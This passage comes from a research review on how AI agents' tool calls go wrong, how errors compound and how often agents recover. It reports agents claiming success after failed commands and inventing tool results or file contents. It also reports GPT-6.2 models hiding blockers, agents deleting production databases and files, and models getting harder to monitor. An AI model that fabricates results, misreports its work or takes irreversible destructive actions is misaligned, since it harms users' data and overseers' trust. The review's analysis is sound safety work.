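To find the source of the mismatch, Cheng and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the models' hidden states, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. One classifier predicted whether the model needed a tool, and another predicted whether it was about to call one. Both worked reasonably well on arithmetic, but the classifier for need was less accurate on factual questions. The two classifiers relied on nearly unrelated directions in the hidden states at the point where the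 model produces its first word of output. Cheng and colleagues also traced individual questions and found that in by far the most common type of failure, the hidden state indicated the right decision but the model then took the wrong action.

This probably overstates how much of the error arises between knowing and acting. Cheng and colleagues trained the first classifier to match the true need, so its readings will tend to be right, and most of the remaining disagreement will look like a failure to act. A successful classifier shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the information functions as a belief in the model. Cheng and colleagues accept that this part of their evidence is correlational.

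The information is still usable. When the classifier controlled whether a call started, Qwen3-8B's mismatch on held-out arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model knows which tools a task requires by asking it to name them without using any. In a separate run, the model did the task with tools available. The benchmark has 1,076 tasks, including some that need external tools, some that need none, and some that mix the two.

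On tasks that needed tools, the instruction-following version of Qwen3-235B named the right tools but then used them wrongly or not at all in 43.9% of cases. On mixed tasks, GPT-5.5 got the tools right when asked but then got them wrong during the task in 57.3% of cases.

A third study compared actions with beliefs about the world. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through a small maze with a key, a locked door and a goal. The model saw the maze as a text map and chose one of four moves at a time. Okcu and colleagues used classifiers on the hidden states to estimate where the model took itself to be, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They define the belief-action gap as

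R = max over a′ of E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)],

where a is the move the model made, a′ ranges over all four moves, and g(s, a) is the value of the position that move a leads to from position s. The expectation E runs over the positions that the decoded belief allows. Suppose that belief gives an 80% chance of being in a corridor and a 20% chance of being in a corner. Moving up is worth 1 from the corridor and 0 from the corner, and moving left is worth 0 and 1. A model that moves left then has a gap of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

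Okcu and colleagues found that moves fit the decoded beliefs better after reasoning. The gap averaged 0.467 when they forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. The fit improved even though the decoded beliefs became vaguer, with the classifier's accuracy on the exact cell falling from 34.8% to 13.1%.

The size of the improvement is doubtful because the values behind the "before" figure predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves on held-out data, and random guessing among four moves would get about 25%. The values behind the "after" figure came from a separate fit, which predicted 45.2%.

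### Do these results conflict?

The poker study found that models act on their conclusions, while the other three found that models often don't act on what they know. These results seem to conflict because the studies count different things as a conclusion. In the poker study, it is a word that the model has just written and can see. For Cheng and colleagues, it is a pattern in the hidden states that the model may never put into words. Li, Yue and colleagues collect it in a separate run, so the model has no access to its own answer when it acts.

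In a variant that partly settles the matter, Cheng and colleagues asked each model to state whether a tool was necessary, yes or no, before answering the question. On arithmetic, three of the four models acted against their own yes-or-no answer in 2% to 5% of cases, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 20%. Having its own answer in the context apparently makes a model stick to it, which fits the poker result.

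But the answers were poor. On arithmetic, their correlation with the true need was between 0.07 and 0.23, where 1 is perfect. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every factual question and never used the search tool, so its actions always matched its answers, but those answers were frequently wrong.

So the results are mostly compatible. A model that has written down a decision usually carries it out, though Qwen3-4B acted against its stated answer on 36% of the factual questions. When the model does follow its decision, the errors lie in how it reached that decision. If it writes no decision down, the call may not reflect information the model demonstrably has.

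Asking the models to state a decision also changed whether they called a tool in 18% to 49% of the arithmetic problems, compared with giving them only the question. The low mismatch rates from poker may therefore not hold for agents that aren't told to state a decision. They still suggest that having an agent write an explicit, machine-readable decision before any risky call would be a simple precaution. This would make the call easier to predict from the text, but no more likely to be right.

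### When the machine runs a different command

Even when an agent reasons well and chooses the right call, the machine can still run a different command. The program that runs the agent, often called a harness, passes each shell command through several layers of software, and each layer may parse the text again. For instance, a layer that strips quotation marks turns `console.log("test")`, which prints the word "test", into `console.log(test)`, which looks for a variable named `test`.

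Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in ordinary work in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*. They took 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex had made in 261 sessions on Windows and resent the text of each call along the same path, replacing the real program with a harmless one that reported what it received.

Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. It left short, plain commands unchanged, so it changed about 2.5% of all calls in the sample. In the tests on Linux, Claude Code and Codex changed no calls.

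Many of the changes happened without warning. The Bash tool's most common problem was merging pairs of backslashes. In 80.7% of the affected calls, the wrong action ran with no reported error.

A trace is a poor guide to such failures because it records the command the agent sent and the result it got back, but not what the layers in between received. Yang and colleagues had people label 102 failed calls, and they attributed 56 of the failures to those layers. A Qwen2.5-72B judge that read the traces attributed 97 to the model.

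The agents are often misled too. In one test, 13 models had to save a change to a code repository with a message that contained quotation marks. All 13 wrote a correct command, but the launch method garbled it. Only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message, and 19 ended with the model reporting success. An agent misled this way starts its next turn with a false belief, even though it wrote the command correctly.

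Yang and colleagues also tested the attribution by repairing the layers. They took 173 benchmark failures in which a layer had changed a call, fixed only that layer, and kept all the model's recorded actions the same. The task then succeeded in 137 cases. None of 187 failures without a changed call recovered, which is strong evidence that the layers had caused the failures in the first group.

A wrong effect therefore doesn't prove that a reasoning step was wrong. Anyone investigating a deleted file or a corrupted table should compare the command the tool received with the command in the trace before looking for a faulty inference.

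### Whether the text drives the choice

None of this shows whether the written reasoning is faithful, that is, whether the model relied on it.

Two studies from 2023 established ways to test this. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues put irrelevant cues in the prompt that biased models towards particular answers. According to Wang's summary, the models acted on the cues without mentioning them in their explanations. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or added mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is added, that suggests the model was not relying on that part of the text, although it may have spotted the mistake and ignored it.

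Okcu and colleagues applied the same idea to actions in their maze. They gave gpt-oss-20b the map from one decision and part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The model largely followed the reasoning, even though it described a different situation. It put a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 on the move that went with the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 on the move it had originally made from that map.

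Okcu and colleagues cut the model's reasoning short and added one sentence stating that its second choice was the correct move. If the model had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, it switched every time. At 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases, while a neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6%.

So the text does influence the action, at least for this model. Two qualifications matter when tracing a bad call to a bad step (a single inference).

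The inserted sentence was a conclusion, since it named a move. A mistaken premise, such as a wrong date in the snapshot example, might have much less effect, but this experiment did not test one.

Okcu and colleagues forced the model to answer at many points in its reasoning and found that its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the model also stated its choice in words, it did so a median of 523 tokens (word fragments) after the preference had settled. An error in the second half of a trace may therefore come too late to have caused the action. However, inserting a sentence into the reasoning could still overturn the choice.

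Changes in the model's reported beliefs explained few of the changes in its preferred move. Okcu and colleagues asked the model six questions about the current state of the maze before and after each of 682 points where its preferred move changed. At least one answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 cases. In three other cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. So correcting the facts an agent states might not correct its actions.

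All of these tests need written reasoning to examine, and newer models can do more without it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any working that take strong students about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed problems that take about 6 minutes.

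Any text-based measure can then find faults only in the steps a model writes down, so a trace with no detected faults is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than it used to be. Comparisons between models also become harder to interpret, since a model that writes less may show fewer step errors only because there are fewer steps to check.

### What training for reasoning changes

Some of the results above suggest that reasoning makes a model's tool calls more consistent with what it knows. The gap in the maze narrowed after reasoning, and DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely misapplied its rule. The benchmark by Li, Yue and colleagues allows a closer comparison because it includes three models in both an instruction-following and a reasoning version. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how much the tools a model named ("knowing") or used ("acting") overlapped with the tools the task required.

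| Model and version | Acting, tools required | Knowing, no tool required | Acting, no tool required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B, instruction | 57.3 | 8.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 97.2 | 24.6 | 18.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, instruction | 92.6 | 29.2 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 96.2 | 44.7 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, instruction | 94.5 | 39.5 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 95.9 | 40.0 | 22.4 |

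The reasoning versions were better at using tools when a task required them, and Qwen3-235B improved greatly. They were also better at recognizing, when asked, that a task required no tools. But on those tasks, two of the three were worse at avoiding tools, and the third barely changed. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged that it needed no tool but used one anyway in 42% of these tasks.

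*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) measures a related problem, tool hallucination, which roughly means calling tools that do not exist or do not suit the task. In controlled experiments, methods that strengthened reasoning raised task performance and the rate of tool hallucination together. This held for reinforcement learning, for distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and for models with a switchable reasoning mode. Training on mathematics alone, without tools, also raised the rate. Further tests linked the increase to the reasoning itself more than to reinforcement learning in general.

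The two sets of findings may be compatible. If a model has become readier to call tools, it would do better when a task needs one and worse when none is needed or none fits, though this explanation is a guess. The side effect does not look inevitable, since GPT-5 scored 58.5 for holding back from tool calls, the best of the 18 models in the benchmark. But the newer GPT-5.5 scored 32.7, so later models do not always do better.

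How much this matters for safety depends on what the tools do. For the tasks that required no tool, Li, Yue and colleagues used jobs such as translation and summarizing, where a needless call wastes time and money but changes nothing outside the model. Their results do not show whether reasoning models are as likely to make needless calls that write or delete data.

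## How one wrong step spreads and how often agents recover

An agent that makes a bad tool call usually keeps going and works from whatever the call returned. The damage depends on whether the first error causes others and how soon the agent repairs it. A step here usually means one full turn of the agent's loop.

### The compounding arithmetic

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and errors are independent, it gets 20 steps in a row right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If it also repairs half of its errors immediately, only 2.5% of steps leave a lasting error, and the probability of finishing all 20 steps without one is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%.

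Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same model to work out how long a task an agent can finish. With a step accuracy of p, the chance of success after t steps is pᵗ, so the length at which the success rate falls to s is

H_s(p) = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives a task length of about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step and 69 steps at 99%. A few points of accuracy per step therefore make a large difference on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the formula simplifies by assuming that accuracy is the same at every step, regardless of what happened before, and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

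*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of prediction using chains of up to 20 subtasks on simulated web services. Models also attempted each subtask on its own. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% on chains of 20, but its actual rate was 72.7%. Across all 19 models, excluding the chain families with suspect tasks, the predicted pass rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

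Some of that gap comes from the grading. A chain's grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier results that later work depends on, so an agent can skip or botch something in the middle and still pass. The median passing run on the 20-subtask chains made only 14 tool calls. Wan and colleagues also point to a real effect in which a model that handles the early part of a chain tends to handle the rest, so failures are concentrated in certain chains instead of spread randomly across subtasks. They do not estimate how much of the gap each factor explains.

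The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It describes the outcomes of long runs as bimodal, meaning that runs either go fine or go badly wrong, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

### Errors come in clusters

Step-by-step labels show the same thing more directly. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 traces of agents that fixed GitHub issues, worked in a terminal or analysed biological data. The agents ran on models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. Every step in the GitHub and terminal traces had a label of correct or incorrect, which gives the following error rates.

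| Kind of work | Error rate after a correct step | Error rate after a wrong step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use (terminal) | 5.3% | 58.1% |

If the software-engineering rates held at every step, agents would get about 95% of their steps right in the long run, as in the opening example. They would get through 20 steps without an error about 53% of the time, compared with 37% if the same errors were independent. Because the errors cluster, more runs would have none, but the remaining runs would have more errors each on average. If the computer-use rates held at every step, an error would begin a streak of about 2.4 wrong steps on average.

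The labels alone do not prove that one error causes the next, because some tasks are hard from start to finish and would produce clusters of errors even if each error arose independently. Rahman and colleagues had model judges sort the errors into fresh ones and ones inherited from earlier errors. The share judged fresh fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, which suggests that inherited errors build up. But the two judges agreed only moderately on which errors were fresh (Cohen's κ of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

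Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier errors cause later ones by editing the history that a model sees. In their task, which requires no planning or outside knowledge, the model gets a word each turn, looks up its number in a dictionary in the prompt and adds it to a running total. They replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

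Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even for Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and they suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will follow errors with more errors.

The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning made them less likely to imitate their context, or because their reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the prompt. Their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Ignoring earlier answers works for a sum in which each addition is a separate task, but an agent can't ignore its history when it has to use an account name it found ten calls ago.

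### One wrong argument in the first call

The most direct evidence on tool calls comes from an experiment in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026). The agents used simulated tools to answer requests about weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. Each model did the same task twice, once undisturbed and once with a single wrong argument in its first tool call.

Gurram's software made the substitution after the model had written the call and before the tool ran. It might swap London for Manchester, one patient's identifier for another's, or a date for one 180 days away. The new value was always schema-valid, meaning it had the right format and the tool would accept it. The agent then received the result of the altered call and carried on. It could not reject the altered argument, but it could notice, for example, that the result was for the wrong city and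 repeat the call.

A program called the validator scored the runs. It made four checks, and a run had to pass all of them:

- Tools: the agent executed every call that the task required, in the right order where order mattered.
- Parameters: each of those calls ran with the right arguments. This check uses the arguments that the tool received, so an altered call fails unless the agent repeats it correctly.
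- State: if the task involved writing data, the changes matched those the task called for. Read-only tasks pass automatically.
- Answer: the final answer contained every required value, and the values in it came from the correct observation, from the request or from a simple calculation on them.

Across 1,085 pairs of runs and seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% in clean runs to 74.5% in runs altered by substituting a wrong argument, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). Only the altered run failed in 286 pairs, and only the clean run failed in 47. After the substitution, agents failed 55% of the tasks they had solved in the clean runs.

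The effect was larger where the altered call had a real chance to do damage. In 376 pairs, the altered run executed at least one call and none of its calls failed validation. There the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, an increase of 44.7 points, and two thirds of the tasks that the agents would otherwise have solved went wrong. (Gurram picked out these pairs by what happened in the altered run, so this second figure is a description, not a clean causal estimate.)

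Agents rarely recovered. In 157 of the 286 pairs that turned from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In 135 of those 157, the final answer also contained values that the correct observation did not support. The parameter check automatically fails runs that never make the correct call, even if the final answer is fine, but that could explain only about 20 of the 157 failures.

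### Why a panel of models missed the effect

Gurram also had three models (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini) judge the same pairs by majority vote. By this measure, the increase was 2.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

The judges compared each answer with a reference text stored in the benchmark, but those texts described the task without giving its solution. From a reference such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", a judge can't know whether the temperature in an answer is the one the tool returned. The panel rejected 67.2% of answers from clean runs and 69.7% of those from altered runs, so there were few acceptable answers that the wrong argument could make unacceptable. A cruder scoring method, which looked for words from the reference in the answer, found slightly fewer errors after the substitution than before.

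The validator is more believable because it has access to what the tools should have returned. When Gurram reran 10,396 logged calls, the simulator reproduced every result. On 85 runs that people had also labelled, the validator disagreed with the majority of three annotators 18 times. The correct tool results supported the validator in 16 of those cases and the annotators in none. The annotators had seen the same uninformative references as the judges. But Gurram developed the validator while looking at parts of the same data, so some of its rules may work better on this benchmark than on others.

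### Two models that only looked robust

The table gives the validator's error rates for each model in the paired experiment. The last column shows how often, in the altered runs, the model reported a tool result without executing any tool.

| Model | Wrong, clean run | Wrong, altered run | Increase in points | Invented tool result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 53.1% | 89.1% | 36.0 | 18.0% |
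| o3-mini | 22.9% | 57.1% | 34.3 | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.3% | 75.4% | 33.1 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 62.3% | 32.6 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.7% | 58.3% | 24.6 | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.9% | 69.7% | 2.9 | 14.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 94.9% | 95.4% | 0.6 | 38.5% |

Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4o-mini seem barely affected by the wrong argument because they often ran no tool, not because they handled it well. Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually no call to alter. GPT-4o-mini executed none in 95 of its 175, and many of the calls it did write failed validation and never ran. Ranking models by how little an injected error changes their results therefore rewards models that don't use their tools.

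Gurram tested 13 models for invented results and found rates from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are lower bounds, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a model judge flagged.

The harness caused much of the problem because it allowed a model to write a tool call and a final answer in the same response. When both were present, it took the answer and never ran the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 altered runs in which a proprietary model executed no tool. The answer then contained the model's prediction of the tool's result. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its native tool-calling interface.

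Gurram also tested a lightweight monitor that withholds the answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no observation. With GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%, but it withheld a third of all answers to do so. Withholding the same number at random would have reduced the share to 37.1%. Those figures use the text-matching score; under the validator, the monitor did worse than random withholding. It also did not help against schema-valid wrong arguments, because they cause no tool errors. Its error check fired on 3.2% of altered runs and 3.5% of clean ones.

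These findings may not fully apply to current agents, because the models are old by late-2026 standards and the tools were simple simulations. The harness also hid the tools' parameter formats from the models, which caused many failed calls. When Gurram showed GPT-4o-mini the formats, its accuracy on clean runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Each model did each version of a task only once, so some of the differences within pairs are due to chance.

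In the experiment, the wrong value was also introduced in the call, while the agent's reasoning stayed correct. An agent that asked for London and got Manchester can see the mismatch. If it had wrongly reasoned that the user meant Manchester, the result would have matched the call, and the agent would have had less reason to check. The experiment may therefore underestimate how far reasoning errors spread, but nobody has yet run the same test with errors in the reasoning.

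### How often agents repair their mistakes

Researchers can learn little from injected errors about how agents handle their own mistakes. To study those mistakes, Duan and colleagues built ReInBench, a dataset of 1,259 traces from agents working on websites and in desktop applications. Two models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. They counted 1,403 errors, of which the agents repaired 725, or 52%, without outside help.

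How often agents repair their errors depends on the model and the setting. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 repaired 60.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. On the tasks where all three made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still about 20 percentage points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On web tasks, an agent running on GPT-5 repaired 32.8%, but the tasks and the software around the model were both different, so this does not show that GPT-5 is worse at recovery.

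The median delay from error to repair was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. The longest delay was 78 steps. Agents usually noticed a problem within about one step, but the time they took to fix it varied more. In 172 cases, the agent repaired the error without visible signs of having noticed it, for instance by leaving a pointless loop between two product pages.

These medians cover only the errors that agents repaired, so they make recovery look faster than it is. About 45% of the desktop errors were still uncorrected when the trace ended.

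Repairing only some of the errors seems to help little. In 727 traces that contained errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they repaired every error, 18.0% of those where they repaired some and 20.6% of those where they repaired none. Part of that difference is probably because agents are more likely both to fix their errors and to finish when the task is easy. Repairing one error may also help an agent repair similar ones later in the run. After a first repair, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type, though an agent may simply be good at one kind of repair.

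Rahman and colleagues report a lower recovery rate, 30.5% of runs that contained a mistake. They count a recovery only if the agent goes on to solve the whole task, whereas Duan and colleagues count the repair of a single error, so the two rates do not conflict.

In 38.5% of the runs, the agents never noticed the first mistake. Without a prompt from the environment, they caught it in only about one run in seven. Software-engineering agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages alerted them to what they had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to poorer feedback, which left those agents unable to confirm a fix.

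### Predicting recovery and helping it along

If an agent will probably fix an error by itself, intervening wastes effort and may disrupt the agent. Duan and colleagues therefore trained a predictor, ReCoF, to estimate at the moment of an error whether the agent will repair it. ReCoF is given the goal and up to five recent steps. It combines patterns learned from earlier errors with an assessment from a language model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

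ReCoF's Macro-F1, a score that balances precision and recall for both outcomes, was between 73% and 74% for all three desktop models. GLM-5.3-Flash on its own scored between 62% and 73%. ReCoF correctly flagged 75% of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never repaired, 64% of those of Sonnet 4.5 and 59% of those of Kimi K2.5. A system that helped an agent only when ReCoF flagged an error would therefore miss at least a quarter of the errors that needed help. The test set had only 238 errors, and Duan and colleagues did not try acting on the predictions.

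In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that watches an agent and offers advice when it detects a loop, a stall or an unsupported claim. They took 200 points at which Sentry would have stepped in and continued each run with and without its advice. The agent, running on Qwen3.5-9B, recovered from the immediate problem in 33.5% of cases without the advice and 60.5% with it.

The benefit to the final result was smaller. Scores improved in 74 of the 200 pairs, stayed the same in 101 and got worse in 25. Advice can do harm when nothing is wrong. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, intervening without first checking that the agent needed help lowered its average reward from 0.170 to 0.136. Sentry itself judged whether the agent had recovered, though human reviewers agreed with 82% of a sample of those judgments.

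### How the error message arrives

The right response to a failed tool call depends on why it failed. An agent should try again after a dropped connection, fill in an empty argument, and stop and tell the user if the server refused access. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that the position of the error message in the conversation affects which of these a model does, even when the wording is the same.

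One study tested 13 open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Agents normally receive an error as the tool's reply. In the first round of six models, five retried a call at most 37% of the time after a temporary failure reported this way, and one of those five never retried. Either restating the error in a note within the user's turn or adding a sentence of advice to the tool's reply improved the choice of action in five of the six models.

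However, the note's effect depended on how Woo and colleagues presented it. When they added the note but removed the failed call from the conversation, Llama-3.3-70B stopped after a hopeless error only 2% of the time, compared with 95% with the ordinary message. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user turn after it, the model stopped 100% of the time.

They built this last arrangement into the software that runs the models and tested it on public benchmarks. On ToolMaze, which injects tool failures, it raised success on visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. On Loud/Quiet, a set of longer tasks, it made no measurable difference. The software had to infer the kind of failure from the text, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the visible errors in ToolMaze.

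A small test with a coding agent is more relevant to safety. The agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access and write the results to a file. With ordinary error messages, it wrote a results file anyway in 33% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. It must have invented the contents, since it never got the data. With the new arrangement, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The percentages are rough because the test had only six tasks.

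### Errors in the agent's own text

Evidence also suggests that agents have a particular weakness in correcting what they wrote themselves. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They repeated the test with the same claim also presented as coming from outside, in a user message, a tool result or stored memory.

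In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the outside sources made the model significantly more likely to label the claim wrong. The gains ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, went from 53.3% to 93.3% on arithmetic, and Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 86.7%. Repeating the claim as the model's own thought barely helped Qwen2.5-72B, so repetition does not explain the difference.

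Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check the claim but have not learned to treat their own thoughts as something they can reject. That conclusion may be too general, since each combination had only 30 tasks, all chosen because the model had let the error pass when not asked for an audit. Models trained to reason did better from the start. gpt-oss-20B flagged 76.7% of the errors in its own text, and DeepSeek-R1 flagged all of its own in a smaller check.

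Changing the label also did little to improve the final answers. The models often worked out the correct value again without mentioning the mistake. For an agent, this is only a partial fix, because the false claim stays in the prompt for later steps, and anyone who reads the trace sees two incompatible statements and can't tell which one the agent relied on. The models also sometimes failed to recover from the planted error. In a separate test on problems that Qwen2.5-72B had previously solved, the model adopted a false claim about 83% of the time when it came from the model's own thoughts, but at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from outside.

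### Recovery before the first irreversible call

The 60% in the opening arithmetic was based on the assumption that agents repair errors at once. A delay of two steps hardly matters for finishing a task, but recovery prevents harm only if it comes before the first irreversible call that depends on the error. If the agent that mistakes the production account for the test account in the earlier example deletes snapshot P and checks the account name two steps later, the backup is lost, even though the agent noticed its error as fast as a typical repair in ReInBench.

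Recovery statistics do not measure whether an agent has undone the damage from its error. ReInBench counts an error as repaired once the agent has found a valid alternative route to its goal, even though some damage could remain. Solving the task does not show that the damage was undone either. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their traces. Three quarters of these were irreversible, and some occurred in runs that the benchmark scored as solved.

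Agents mainly notice mistakes when the environment returns an error, and that feedback is likely to be missing when it is needed most. A deletion with valid credentials and a valid argument returns a success message, even if it deletes the wrong data. Software-engineering agents recover often because they have tests, but a program's tests will not normally fail because a backup was deleted. A read-only check before the deletion, such as looking up the account name, is therefore more useful than being good at recovering afterwards.

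Some attempts at recovery are dangerous. A call that times out may still have gone through, so an agent that repeats it could make a payment twice. Woo and colleagues used read-only tools throughout their controlled studies and warn that advice to retry should be limited to calls that are safe to repeat. For other calls, the agent or its software should first check whether the original call worked.

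When an agent can't repair an error, a person sometimes can, but only if the agent mentions it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

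## When a wrong step becomes a security failure

An agent that mistakes the production account for the test account loses a backup only if several other things are also true. In the earlier example, the credentials allowed the deletion, the company needed snapshot P, nothing tested whose account it was, and the snapshot was still gone after the run ended. In general, a reasoning error becomes a security failure when four conditions hold together:

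- Authority: the agent can make the call succeed.
- Stakes: the call affects data or a system that matters to somebody.
- No check: nothing tests the faulty premise or inference before the call takes effect.
- Persistence: the effect outlasts the run.

This is a working test rather than a standard definition, and it helps to try it on some simple cases.

Suppose an agent with read-only access tells a manager that a supplier's safety certificate is valid, but the certificate lapsed last year. This is a wrong answer but not a security failure, because the agent's calls changed and disclosed nothing. Any harm comes later, if the manager signs a contract without checking. If every wrong answer counted, "security failure" would mean little more than "mistake", although Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, rightly points out that bad information can do real damage because people and other software act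 on what agents report. The distinction is less clear when no person reviews the answer before it takes effect. If an answer of "valid" automatically releases a payment, it works like an argument in a tool call.

Sending the salary file to the wrong contact meets all four conditions. The agent has permission to read the file and send email, because the task requires both. The file is confidential, nothing checks whether the agent chose the right contact, and the disclosure can't be undone once the recipient has read the email. Restoring a backup wouldn't help, because the company never lost the file.

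A deletion is harder to classify when the data is later restored from a backup. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its database on a Friday in April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Crane, reports that on Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of who they were. The hosting provider later recovered the data, but the firms didn't have it when they needed it. "Outlasts the run" therefore can't mean "is permanent". If an agent deletes a table and restores it a minute later, before anyone needs it, that is closer to a near miss, although NIST's definition of a loss of availability sets no minimum duration.

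### Five losses in the same form

The table sets out five real losses. The premises are reconstructions, and some have much better support than others.

| Incident | Premise | Inference | Call | Missing check | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | The new folder exists | The files can go into it | One `move` command per file | Listing the new folder | Every file except the last one moved |
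| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | Terraform's records list only new, unwanted resources | Terraform created them, so it should remove them | `terraform destroy` | Reading the list of resources first | The production database and servers, later recovered |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The deletion will affect only the staging environment | Deleting the volume will fix a login problem | `volumeDelete` | Looking up what used the volume | The production database, later recovered |
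| Supabase project, July 2026 | Either the database is disposable or the command will not alter it | It can serve as Prisma's scratch database | `prisma migrate diff` with the production address | Checking the address and what the option does | All 22 tables, partly restored |
| Windows junctions, September 2026 | Everything under the test folder belongs to the test environment | It is safe to delete | A deletion that followed links out of the folder | Looking for links | About 48,000 files and the project's Git history |

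Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to rename his working folder and move the contents into a new sub-folder. According to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), the agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was running in and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded. When the destination doesn't exist, the Windows `move` command renames the file instead, so each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before.

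The agent checked the wrong folder to see whether the move had worked. Vanlightly, who read the transcript, reports that the agent listed the source folder, found it empty and declared this stage complete. That folder would have been empty even if the move had failed.

The first error here is a false premise, and every step after it is an accumulation error. How the premise arose is less clear. WinBuzzer says the agent failed to recognize an unsuccessful command, which suggests it misread an observation. The agent later guessed that the command had failed silently, in which case there was no error message to misread. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to a purported record of the whole session, which makes this loss easier to check than most.

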